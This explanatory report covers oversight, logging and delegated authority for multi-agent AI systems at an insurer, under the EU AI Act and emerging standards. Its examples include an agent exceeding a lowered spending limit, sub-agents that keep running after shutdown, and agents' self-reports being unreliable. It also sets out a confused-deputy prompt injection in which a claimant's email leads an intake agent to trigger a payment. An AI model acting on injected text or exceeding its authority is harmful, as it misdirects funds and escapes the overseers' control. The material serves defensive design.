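Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse a result, and bring the system to a safe stop. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In an orchestration, a stop button that halts the lead agent while its sub-agents keep emailing applicants probably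 does not provide a safe stop.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who understands the software well but cannot suspend the ranking would not meet this requirement. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's operation, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and tell applicants that it is using such a system to help make decisions about them.

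If the insurer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform both the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act). After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that discriminated unlawfully could qualify. If the insurer cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty.

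Under Article 72, providers must also collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Under Article 73, they must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner for deaths and the most widespread harm. Before informing the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that updates its agents daily would need to preserve the affected version.

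Article 27 requires the impact assessment for health insurance pricing. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, the people likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if those risks materialise. The insurer can take much of this from its existing description of the work. The European Commission has published a draft template for comment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

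A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Since the July 2026 amendments, an equality body can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the deployer.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The insurer has just under a year to prepare its applicant-ranking and health-pricing systems.

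A high-risk system already on the market or in service on the relevant date is exempt from these rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The exemption is of little use to a deployer whose architecture changes often. If the insurer launched its ranking system in November 2027 and split it among four agents in February 2028, the redesign could end the exemption, and the logging and oversight would have to be ready by then. Building them in from the start would be safer.

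The original Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on the technical requirements for high-risk systems and on responsibilities along the supply chain. The Omnibus adds Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, to the topics the guidelines must cover. Guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start.

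### Standards that could fill in the detail

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but the system of a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, once the Official Journal has published its reference. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published a standard on quality management for providers, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated that month, lists the rest as still in development.

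The draft standard most relevant to observation, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight when Nannini and colleagues described it in April 2026. Those subjects are now split across three parts. Part 1, the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), covers only logging. It went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026 and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027, only six months before the Annex III duties start. Part 2, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers transparency. Part 3, on human oversight, appeared in Germany on 7 August as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and is open for comment until 7 October.

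Deployers can use two ideas from the logging draft now, although these provisions may still change before publication. First, the draft counts as an event "an expected change of circumstances or of states which does not occur". If a recruiter was supposed to review a rejection and did not, the missing review is an event to log. Second, the draft ties log retention to the kind of harm. If a harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take far longer than six months.

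ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European version, entered its comment stage in November 2025, and the May 2026 logging draft already cites a final draft of it. ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance on human oversight. Neither ISO/IEC document was a published harmonised standard in October 2026, so following them could improve an insurer's practice but would not create a presumption that the insurer complies with the Act.

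Outsiders have struggled to follow this work. Nannini and colleagues could describe only the scope of the drafts that had not reached public enquiry, because those drafts were confidential at the time. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). For now, an insurer choosing a logging tool can ask its supplier to commit to adapting the tool once the final standard appears.

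### Frameworks written for agents

Some frameworks outside the EU explicitly address AI agents, but they are not legally binding. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define checkpoints where a person must approve an action. A company can follow this advice whether it runs one agent or ten, as long as it attaches the checkpoints to actions such as sending a rejection.

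The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on the security and identity of agents. The initiative could eventually make it easier to tell which agent acted for whom, but it does not require deployers to log anything.

AIUC-1, a private certification standard for agents, requires logging to support investigations and audits. This requirement applies to companies that seek the certificate or whose customers require certification by contract. An insurer could likewise require certification from the company that grades its applicants' tests.

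The Australian study by Reid and colleagues is also guidance and makes no policy recommendations. It identifies who can act on each risk, which helps an insurer find the controls it cannot operate alone. The AI Act's list of duties is less useful for this.

### Duties that assume a fixed system

A redesign affects some of the AI Act's duties more than others. The table sorts the main ones, along with the logging draft's traceability test.

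| Duty | Who acts | Does it hold whatever the architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Assign competent overseers with authority (Article 26) | Deployer | Yes |
| Tell people that a high-risk system helps to decide about them (Article 26) | Deployer | Yes |
| Suspend a system that presents a risk (Article 26) | Deployer | Yes, though several companies may have to act |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | The period does, but each company keeps only its own part |
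| Record events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | Yes, if the whole system has a provider |
| Monitor on the basis of the instructions for use (Articles 13 and 26) | Deployer | No. The instructions describe the system as supplied, plus planned changes |
| Report incidents to the provider (Article 26) | Deployer | No. A chain may have several providers |
| Monitor performance after release (Article 72) | Provider | No. One company needs data from the whole system |
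| Check operation against the version placed on the market (draft prEN 18229-1) | Provider or authority | No. There has to be a stable version to compare with |

The last row comes from CEN's definition of traceability. The logs must allow a provider or authority to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Intended purpose can be checked for any design, but a match with the marketed version is difficult to verify when a lead agent creates new sub-agents for every job, unless the provider defines the "version" as a set of limits within which the system may vary.

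Neutral wording may be enough despite these gaps. The Commission points out that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently, so a special law for agents would invite disputes about which systems it covered, and it might be out of date by the time it applied. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that high-risk agentic systems whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, the neutral wording already keeps such systems off the market until someone can trace what they do.

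The other reading is that agents need their own rules. Nannini and colleagues cite legal scholars who think the Act assumes discrete products, static risks and fixed roles. They also cite a Future Society report that predicts the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". Since the July amendments, the term "Agentic AI" has appeared once in the Act, in an annex of codes for the bodies that carry out conformity assessments. It is listed under emerging technologies without a definition and creates no duty for deployers.

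The first reading is more convincing for a system that one company has assembled. If the insurer builds its own applicant-ranking system from bought-in services, it is probably the provider of the whole system, and Article 12 already obliges it to make that system traceable. That may be expensive, but it is clear who has to do it. The problem is harder when nobody assembled the system. Suppose an applicant's personal agent negotiates an interview with the insurer's recruitment agent, and a miscommunication between the two means the applicant does not get the job. The insurer has a record of its half of the exchange, but no company is the provider of the two agents together, and the Act does not require anyone to keep a joint record of what they agreed.

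## Linking every action to a person or organisation that answers for it

Most of what an insurer's agents do happens inside the company, where the insurer can see every step and set every permission. It can therefore trace each of these actions to the agent that took it, the authority behind it and the person who answers for it. When agents from two organisations negotiate, there may be no single company that controls both sides.

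### How authority passes from a person to a sub-agent

A delegation chain is the sequence of permissions from the principal to the agent that finally acts. Suppose the insurer's system assesses a burst-pipe claim at $3,200. The insurer is the principal, and on its behalf the head of home claims has authorised the orchestrator to read claim files, request documents and pay up to $5,000 per claim. The orchestrator permits the assessment agent to read this one file but not to pay. It then permits the payment agent to make one payment of $3,200 on this claim, to the claimant's verified account, within the next hour. The payment system checks the whole chain before it releases any money.

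Each grant is narrower than the one before it, which limits the damage when something goes wrong. A model may misread an instruction, or a malicious document in the claim file may manipulate it, but an agent that can make only one payment of $3,200 can't do much harm either way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes what can happen without such limits. The orchestrator summarises the user's request, a sub-agent receives only part of it, and the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. Nobody can then connect the call to what the user approved.

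Recording who delegated to whom doesn't limit what each agent is allowed to do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, can already store a nested list of who acted for whom, but doesn't calculate a narrower permission at each step. The insurer could have a perfect record of the chain even if every agent in it had authority to pay any claim.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a way to enforce the narrowing. Each agent that delegates cryptographically signs the new grant. Before an action, a checker works back from the last grant to the first, verifying each signature and confirming that no grant has been revoked or is wider than the one above it. It never relies on the result of an earlier check. Separate rules limit which types of agents may delegate to which, and how long the chain of grants can get.

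The check has to happen when the agent acts because permissions can change during a job. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. While the agent negotiates over several days, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit, and the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

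A credential can still be valid after circumstances have made it unsafe to use. If security staff discover that a malicious document has compromised the intake agent, the payment agent further down the chain may still have a working permission. In such cases, *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes restricting the affected branch of work without waiting for anyone to revoke the credential, while leaving unrelated work alone.

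Some limits cannot be written into a credential. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that one agent identity protocol sets a spending ceiling for each credential but keeps no running balance, so two payment agents with a $5,000 ceiling each could pay $10,000 on one claim. This is another reason the payment system should enforce the limit on the claim's running total. Combining permissions causes a similar problem. As *Bounded Agents* points out, a credential that lets an agent read documents and send email does not prevent it from emailing confidential documents to an outsider.

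These methods are still new, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the general approach as a design intuition shared by a small number of early sources. It remains unsettled how to describe a task precisely enough for a machine and clearly enough for the person who approves it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that it is easier to restrict which resources an agent can reach than to restrict everything it might do. The insurer, for example, could enforce a permission to "read this claim's file" but not one to "do whatever is needed to settle the claim", which is too vague.

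### Naming each running agent and its owner

If the insurer runs twenty copies of its payment agent, a log entry that names only "payment agent" does not show which copy acted. Each running copy needs its own identifier, which the insurer should never reuse, so that the records still make sense after that copy has stopped. The credential a copy uses to prove its identity should expire quickly, so that anyone who steals it has little time to use it.

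*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., 2025) distinguishes delegation from impersonation. An agent that impersonates a user acts under the user's identity, so the service's log may not show which of them acted. Under delegation, the credential contains both identities, so the log can record who authorised the action and which copy of the agent performed it.

The insurer also needs to record an owner for each agent, who is often a different person from the user. A claims handler who starts a job did not choose the agent's tools or write its instructions. The owner oversees the agent's configuration and behaviour. For home claims, this could be the head of home claims, who is already responsible for that work. A sub-agent that exists for ten minutes can inherit its owner from the agent that created it.

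Owners change jobs and agents are retired, so the register needs updating. South and colleagues describe a proposed extension to SCIM, a standard that companies use to create and remove employees' accounts automatically. The extension would give each agent an entry with its own owner and group memberships. When the insurer retires an agent, it should remove this entry as well as revoke the agent's current credential. Otherwise, the agent's registration and other systems' trust in the agent may remain, and an attacker could exploit them later.

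The software that checks permissions should write the log entry, because an agent's own account of its conduct is weak evidence. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls such accounts a "post-hoc mirage" and argues that only records the infrastructure captured at the time should count as the truth. An agent's explanation may still give investigators a useful lead, but they have to check it against those records.

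### How the link breaks inside one company

The most basic failure is a shared credential. Three departments share the account behind the water-damage refusal, for example, so the log records them all under one name. If an agent borrows an employee's login, the log may appear to show that a claims handler approved 300 claims at three in the morning. Organisations can fix this by giving each agent its own credential and managing it in the same identity system they use for staff.

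An agent can have its own credential and still serve several principals. Suppose the insurer uses one document agent for both home claims and recruitment, and the log identifies the agent but leaves the principal blank or records the same default for every task. The insurer can prevent this by refusing to start a task until the request names a principal. It should also give each task a separate context (the working text the model sees), because models cannot reliably track which user may see which information. If tasks share a context, details of a job applicant's health could end up in a letter about a claim.

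A third failure, which security engineers call the confused deputy, occurs when an agent uses its permission on behalf of another agent that lacks it. Suppose a claimant's email contains the sentence "the insurer has agreed to release $2,000 for emergency repairs". The intake agent, which cannot make payments, passes this to the payment agent as an instruction, and the payment agent pays. According to Reid and colleagues, language models are especially vulnerable to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction.

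This failure is harder to spot in the records because both agents used their own valid credentials and the payment agent was allowed to pay claims. However, there was no grant for this particular payment. The intake agent requested it, but the authority to pay should have come from the orchestrator. To prevent such payments, the payment system must require a grant that names the claim and the amount, and must never treat another agent's request as proof of authority. The same rule should apply when an agent creates a new agent, because otherwise an agent that cannot pay could create one that can.

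Finally, sub-agents may keep running after the orchestrator that created them stops. If an engineer shuts down the orchestrator at 14:00 and its fraud agent is still searching customer files at 16:00, the log will contain actions by an agent whose orchestrator has already stopped. A simple automated search can find these actions if the log links each sub-agent to the orchestrator that created it. Shutting down the orchestrator should also shut down its sub-agents. If the shutdown signal fails, time limits can still stop them, and caps on their number and resource use limit the damage.

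Shutdown is more complicated when a sub-agent is shared, because the fraud agent may also be working on motor claims under separate authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that revokes individual links in the delegation chain. The fraud agent would lose access to home claims but could continue with motor claims as long as one independent line of authority remained valid.

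How easily an insurer can revoke a credential also depends on how it issues them. South and colleagues compare two methods. In the first, agents ask a central server for each narrower credential, which adds delay but makes revocation simpler. In the second, an agent can create a narrower credential without contacting anyone, but there is no clear way to cancel credentials immediately once other agents have passed them on. An insurer running its own agents can usually accept the delay. Where it can't, it can limit how many times each credential works, so that one issued for a single payment can't be used for a second, even if revocation comes late.

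### What a deployer can see in each of the three tiers

The three tiers of governance that Reid and colleagues describe (singular, federated and open) also differ in the basis for trust. Under singular governance, the deployer trusts agents because it knows where they came from. Under federated governance, trust comes from a shared agreement or a platform. In open environments, agents must verify each other or proceed without trust.

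| Tier | What the insurer can observe directly | What it must obtain by contract | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: the insurer governs every agent | Every agent's permissions, tool calls and messages | Notice of changes to rented models, and any records that only the model's provider holds | Whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its output |
| Federated: several organisations under shared rules | Its own agents, and what they send and receive | The other organisations' records, versions and incident reports | Whatever the others have not agreed to disclose, and patterns across participants that nobody monitors jointly |
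| Open: no common authority | Its own agents, and what the other side sends | Nothing from an unknown party. A willing one may prove its identity through a voluntary standard | Who is behind an unidentified agent, or whether several such agents belong to one person |

Renting a model does not by itself move the insurer out of the first tier. Reid and colleagues treat a deployer and the vendor that runs its agent or model as jointly deploying one agent. The insurer has authority over how it uses the agent but may need the vendor's help to investigate a fault.

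An insurer can easily misclassify its claims chat as purely internal, because the chat looks like an internal system but a claimant may connect a personal agent to it. If the claimant has agreed to the insurer's terms of use and the insurer can rely on that agreement, the exchange falls under federated governance. If the claimant is unidentified, the exchange falls in the open tier. The same chat can therefore operate in all three tiers (internal, federated and open) in one afternoon, so the insurer has to determine the tier for each interaction.

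Reid and colleagues recommend linking the logs of different companies under federated governance through a shared identity system and a log that reveals tampering, with each company signing the records of its own agents. A supplier's signature commits it to its record of what its agent did, which makes it harder for the supplier to change its account after a dispute begins. The signature does not prove that the record is accurate.

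Even counting the parties is difficult in open environments. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers found only about 17,000 human principals behind them. Anyone who can create identities easily can use them to fake a good reputation. The technical standards for verifiable identities are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents in general, and nobody can require agents to have them.

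Payment networks have begun to fill part of this gap. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder. This helps with card payments, but not when an unknown agent asks an insurer to change the bank account on a claim.

For that request, the insurer should treat the message as untrusted text, whatever authority the agent claims. It can read the message and open a task, then confirm the new account with the claimant through contact details already on file. If a job applicant's agent agrees an interview time, the insurer can send the details directly to the applicant and ask for confirmation. It still won't know how the other agent works, but it can catch a misunderstanding before the applicant misses the interview.

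### What to ask of a service supplier

The insurer should agree these terms before signing the contract for its fraud check, because it will have less leverage once claims depend on the service.

| Term | What to ask of the fraud-check supplier |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Give notice before changing the model, the fraud rules or any subcontractor, with enough time for the insurer to test the change. Report emergency changes on the same day |
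| Trace identifiers | Accept the insurer's identifier for each claim, attach it to every step, pass it to subcontractors and return it with the result |
| Retention | Keep the records for as long as a claimant can dispute the decision, subject to data protection law |
| Access after an incident | Preserve the affected records and version at once, provide the records within two working days, and answer investigators' questions |
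| Named contact | Name a person who can explain a fraud flag and suspend the service, with a deputy for nights and holidays |

The other terms are much less useful without the trace identifier. If the supplier stores its records under its own numbers, the insurer may have to match them by time and amount, which becomes unreliable when many similar claims arrive together. A draft internet standard, Transaction Tokens for Agents, would pass the identities of the user and the acting agent, along with the context of the request, through a series of calls. In the meantime, the two companies can agree to use a simple shared claim number.

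They should also agree on what their terms mean. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations can use the same field name for different things. If "cleared" means "low fraud score" to the supplier but "documents verified" to the insurer, the system could pay claims on forged invoices even though every message arrived correctly.

Wider access to the records can compromise privacy, since they may contain health details, addresses and photographs of people's homes. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts and describe a paradox in which the logging that supports accountability can become surveillance. The directions they consider promising include layered audit trails and role-based access to incident records. The supplier could, for example, send basic information with every fraud flag and release the full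 record only when someone disputes a claim.

A large supplier may refuse to change its standard contract for a small insurer. The insurer can then look for another supplier or give the service less influence. If the supplier will not explain its flags, a flag should only prompt a claims handler to look for evidence and never be a reason to refuse a claim.

### Which work can move to an outside service

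Some tasks are easy to connect to an outside service but hard to hand over responsibly. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, explain this by separating two boundaries. The interface boundary is where users start tasks and software routes the work. The accountability boundary is where the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility are. Agents make the interface boundary easier to move, but not the accountability boundary.

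Their theory depends mainly on the cost of verifying an output, including checking that the organisation could defend it, and on how far responsibility can shift to another organisation by contract, professional rule or established practice. If verification is cheap and responsibility can shift, the task can become an outside component. Otherwise, the organisation should keep control of the evidence and sign-off, even if it uses outside computing services for parts of the work.

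An insurer can reasonably outsource reading the total from a repair invoice, because a handler can compare the result with the invoice in seconds. Deciding that a leak was gradual damage, which the policy excludes, is poorly suited to outsourcing because checking that decision requires expertise and knowledge of the home, and the insurer still has to justify the refusal to its customer. In a mixed approach, which Hydari and Muzaffar call "dual-track", the insurer could buy the invoice reading and a fraud score while keeping the evidence, the reasons and the final decision in its own system.

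They also warn about "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's decision rules move out of its official systems and into prompts. For example, if a claims handler tells an outside agent to "send anything over $3,000 from a new customer to the fraud check", that instruction becomes company policy for some customers, but it has no owner, version history or test results. If 40 handlers write similar instructions, the insurer has 40 policies to find and reconcile before it can explain why it treated two customers differently.

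Hydari and Muzaffar support their theory with worked examples from fields such as auditing and medicine, not with measurements of how companies performed. The boundary could also move if a supplier offered a warranty or a trusted body certified its outputs, since either would make responsibility easier to transfer. But a warranty that reimburses the insurer for a wrong fraud flag does not give the claimant an explanation. Xian and colleagues make a related distinction for software providers that bundle tools with their own agents. Each provider answers for its bundle, but the user's side answers for failing to choose a suitable provider.

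### When no single agent caused the harm

The fraud loop described earlier may have no decisive step for investigators to find. The insurer still has to decide who will correct the wrong refusals and who will explain them to claimants who write in a second language.

Human organisations have a chain of command for such cases. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that multi-agent systems lack an equivalent, because the orchestrator is nominally in charge but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning, while each sub-agent controls its own step without knowing the wider context. In any case, neither can answer to a claimant or suffer a meaningful sanction. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites company law as a precedent because it can hold a firm liable as a single entity without first dividing responsibility among its employees. Holding the insurer liable still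 leaves open who inside it has to act, as with the water-damage refusal.

The roles that Reid and colleagues suggest fixing in advance can settle this. They include system owners, approval authorities and the owners of particular controls. For home claims, the allocation could look like this:

- The head of home claims answers for the decisions, including their effect on different groups of claimants.
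- The head of engineering answers for the way the agents are connected and for testing them together.
- The fraud manager answers for the rules on what counts as a warning sign.
- The supplier manager answers for getting notices and records from outside companies.

When the pattern of refusals emerges, the head of home claims has to stop automatic refusals for the affected group, inform the claimants and arrange new decisions. Meanwhile, the head of engineering and the fraud manager can examine the loop, and each has to explain the part their role covers.

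This arrangement may seem unfair to a manager who neither caused nor foresaw the harm. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sets out four conditions for legitimate accountability: a party can be responsible only if it contributed to the outcome; its share of the responsibility cannot exceed what it could foresee; at least one party must have a substantial share; and the shares must account for all the responsibility. The paper proves that for some collectives of people and agents, no allocation can satisfy all four. The conditions conflict, for example, if four people could each foresee so little that none can have a share above 20%, because their shares then add up to at most 80%.

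*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) would assign the missing 20% to the institutional layer if that layer had the authority and capacity to close the gap, through measures such as monitoring, incident response or compensation, but failed to do so. In this example, the institutional layer could be the insurer as a whole, or a certification body that approved the system without testing the agents together. The percentages help illustrate the argument, but a claims department probably could not measure them.

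Roles fixed in advance avoid the problem by separating the duty to answer for harm from blame for it. The head of home claims has to explain and repair the harm because it occurred in home claims. Whether they also deserve a reprimand depends on what they could have known and done. An insurer that blames managers whenever they have to answer for harm gives them a reason to hide problems.

### The overseer who takes the blame

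The main objection to naming an overseer is that the person named may be a scapegoat. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to AI. A person near an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. The paper finds this pattern in accounts of the Uber self-driving car crash, the loss of Air France Flight 447 and the Chernobyl disaster. In the Air France case, the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification process recognised, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. The paper warns that putting a "human in the loop" of an AI system can also shift liability to users and contractors.

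A claims handler who has to approve hundreds of decisions a week could easily be recorded as responsible for results they had almost no influence over. The handler's name is on every approval, but other people chose the model, wrote the rules and set the workload, and the handler may see only a summary and a button marked "approve".

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how such restrictions affect overseers by having 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, but a simulated AI system left some participants with only four, two or one of them. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from each other. Participants could also reject every action, but they did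 so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection could not save the drone.

The participants were not professional overseers, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. They made better decisions when the system left them only one action, but having two choices instead of six did not significantly improve their accuracy. A company that cares only about accuracy might therefore prefer to remove the choice. Faas and colleagues question whether it makes sense to require human oversight under those conditions, and warn designers against adding pseudo-choices to make an overseer look responsible. A "reject" button that sends a claim back to the same agents for the same decision would be a pseudo-choice.

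The best reply to the scapegoat objection is that whoever is held responsible must have the power to stop the work. According to Jenkins and colleagues, an effective overseer also needs enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems. The information must arrive in time, because the power to stop the work is of little use if the overseer learns about a problem only after a payment has gone through. The necessary logs may belong to another company, which is another reason to secure access to them by contract.

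Reid and colleagues list practical powers that an overseer may need: stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, withdrawing access to a tool, reversing actions that are not yet final, and switching to manual work. The insurer should write down which of these each person can use without asking permission. It should also have enough staff to handle claims manually for a while, and should not penalise anyone for the backlog caused by a reasonable stop. Otherwise, people may be afraid to use these powers.

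The insurer can use the same list to decide how much each person answers for. The claims handler, who can reject a single claim and see its documents, can reasonably answer for the decision on that claim if they had enough time to read the documents. The head of home claims, who can stop all automatic payments, has to answer for letting them continue after a warning. If neither could have known about a fault or stopped it in time, the executives who approved the system without giving anyone that power answer for it.

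## What to record about the work

An overseer who can stop a payment needs to know which payments are going wrong, and a manager who answers for a payment may have to explain it months later. Both depend on what the system recorded at the time. The minimum record below has eleven entries. They describe the work, so an insurer can fill them in whether it uses one agent, an orchestration or a chain of bought-in services.

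### The eleven entries

| Entry | Question it helps answer | Why the insurer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Work item identifier | Which claim was this for? | Agents and suppliers each use their own numbers |
| Purpose | What was the step meant to achieve? | The same tool call can be a payment, a correction or a test |
| Authority | Who allowed it, and up to what limit? | An agent's technical access may be wider than its permission |
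| Acting instance | Which running copy did it? | Twenty copies can share one name |
| Inputs relied on | What information did the step use, and where did it come from? | Someone may have changed the file since |
| Handoffs | Where did the task, data or authority change hands? | Information can go missing between two steps that each worked |
| Tool calls | What did the agent ask other software to do? | An agent's plan may differ from its actions |
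| Rule applied | Which rule, in which version, allowed the step? | The rule may have changed by the time someone complains |
| Human decisions | What did a person see and decide, and when? | An approval alone does not show what the approver knew |
| Outside effect | What changed outside the system? | A tool call can fail, or run twice |
| Configuration pointer | Which architecture did the work? | Old and new versions can run side by side |

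The insurer needs these entries for every step that changes something outside the agent, passes on a task, data or authority, or produces information that a later step uses. If an entry does not apply, the software should write "none", because a blank could also mean that the logging had failed. For example, a single agent has no handoffs to other agents, so the software should write "none" for that entry.

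Ordinary software logs cover tool calls well but often omit purpose and authority. One reason may be that they are organised around processes, the units in which an operating system runs programs. Foster points out that a process does not represent goals, or authority tied to goals. A log organised this way can record that a program sent $4,800 without recording why, or with whose permission.

Inputs are the hardest entry to fill in, because software can record every document a model received but not which of them determined its output. The insurer can get better evidence for important values. For example, its payment tool can require the agent to name the document an account number came from, then check that the number appears there.

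### One misdirected payment under two designs

Suppose a storm damages a roof, the claimant pays a roofer to repair it, and the insurer agrees to reimburse the claimant $4,800. The claimant's bank account number ends in 2046. The roofer's invoice, which is in the claim file, lists the roofer's account number, ending in 7731. An agent mistakes this for the claimant's number and enters it in the field for the verified account. The payment system checks that the field contains a number but not who entered it, so the money goes to the roofer, who has now been paid twice.

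| Entry for the payment | One agent | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|
| Work item identifier | HC-4471 | HC-4471 |
| Purpose | Reimburse an agreed storm claim | Same |
| Authority | Head of home claims: up to $5,000 per claim | The same grant, narrowed to one payment of $4,800 to this claim's verified account |
| Acting instance | Claims agent, copy 12 | Payment agent, copy 3 |
| Inputs relied on | $4,800, from the agent's own assessment. Account 7731, which the agent copied from the roofer's invoice at 10:42 | $4,800, from the assessment agent. Account 7731, which the intake agent (copy 5) copied from the roofer's invoice at 10:42 |
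| Handoffs | None | Orchestrator to payment agent, 11:15 |
| Tool calls | Read the claim file; send the payment | Same |
| Rule applied | Payment rule, version 6: pay verified accounts only. Passed because the field contained a number | Same |
| Human decisions | None, because the amount was under $5,000 | Same |
| Outside effect | The bank confirms $4,800 to account 7731 at 11:16 | Same |
| Configuration pointer | Snapshot 14 | Snapshot 31 |

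With one agent, the same instance made both the mistake and the payment, so an investigator could find the mistake by reading that agent's steps in order. In the orchestration, the payment agent acted within its grant and paid the account in the "verified" field. An investigator can trace the mistake only because the record includes where the account number came from. If the record had contained just the number, the payment would have looked correct.

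The entry for the rule also includes the reason the check passed, so the insurer can correct the check and look for other payments that passed for the same bad reason.

If the insurer later replaced the intake agent with a document-reading service from another company, it could record the image it sent, the account number it received, the supplier's reference and any version number the supplier reported. It could not record how the service chose the wrong number, but it could show that the mistake happened at the supplier.

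### Following one claim number through many steps

The insurer's claims system creates the claim number when the claimant first makes contact. From then on, the harness should attach it to every message, tool call and sub-agent, because a model that has to copy the number itself may get it wrong. For example, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an AI-written timeline of a project in the AI Village, describes o3 repeatedly sharing incomplete web addresses until people taught the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory. Newer models may copy more reliably, but the system doesn't need to depend on that.

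Each step also gets its own identifier and lists the steps that directly caused it. In the orchestration, the payment to the roofer looks like this:

| Step | What happened | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The orchestrator opens the claim | The claimant's first notice |
| B | The intake agent copies account 7731 into the claim file | A and the invoice |
| C | The assessment agent values the damage at $4,800 | A and the photographs |
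| D | The fraud agent finds no warning signs | A |
| E | The orchestrator orders the payment | C and D |
| F | The payment agent pays account 7731 | E and the number written in B |

The intake, assessment and fraud agents worked in parallel, and the payment depended on both the orchestrator's order and the intake agent's entry in the file. The record is therefore a branching graph, in which a step can have several causes and several consequences. An investigator can go straight from F to B to find out where the account number came from, without reading the fraud check. A chronological list would wrongly suggest that each step led to the next. Time order is even less reliable when several companies are involved, since their clocks may differ.

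Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) call such a structure a provenance graph in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, a manifesto by researchers on composable services. They want it to cover the whole chain from an agent's reasoning to its actions.

### What existing standards supply

Trace Context, a W3C web standard, defines a way to link steps across services. Each service passes the next a short header containing a version number, an identifier for the whole trace, the identifier of the calling step, and flags, one of which indicates whether the caller may have recorded the step. Level 2 adds a flag for randomly generated identifiers but keeps this layout. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, says a request through six services can appear as one connected trace or six unrelated pieces, depending on whether the services passed this context on.

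A Trace Context header identifies only one calling step, so the payment agent's header would lead back to the orchestrator's order but not to the intake agent, which never called the payment agent. A claim may take weeks and generate dozens of traces, so the claim number has to be separate from the trace identifier. The standard also allows a service at the edge of a company's network to replace an incoming trace identifier, which would break the link to a supplier.

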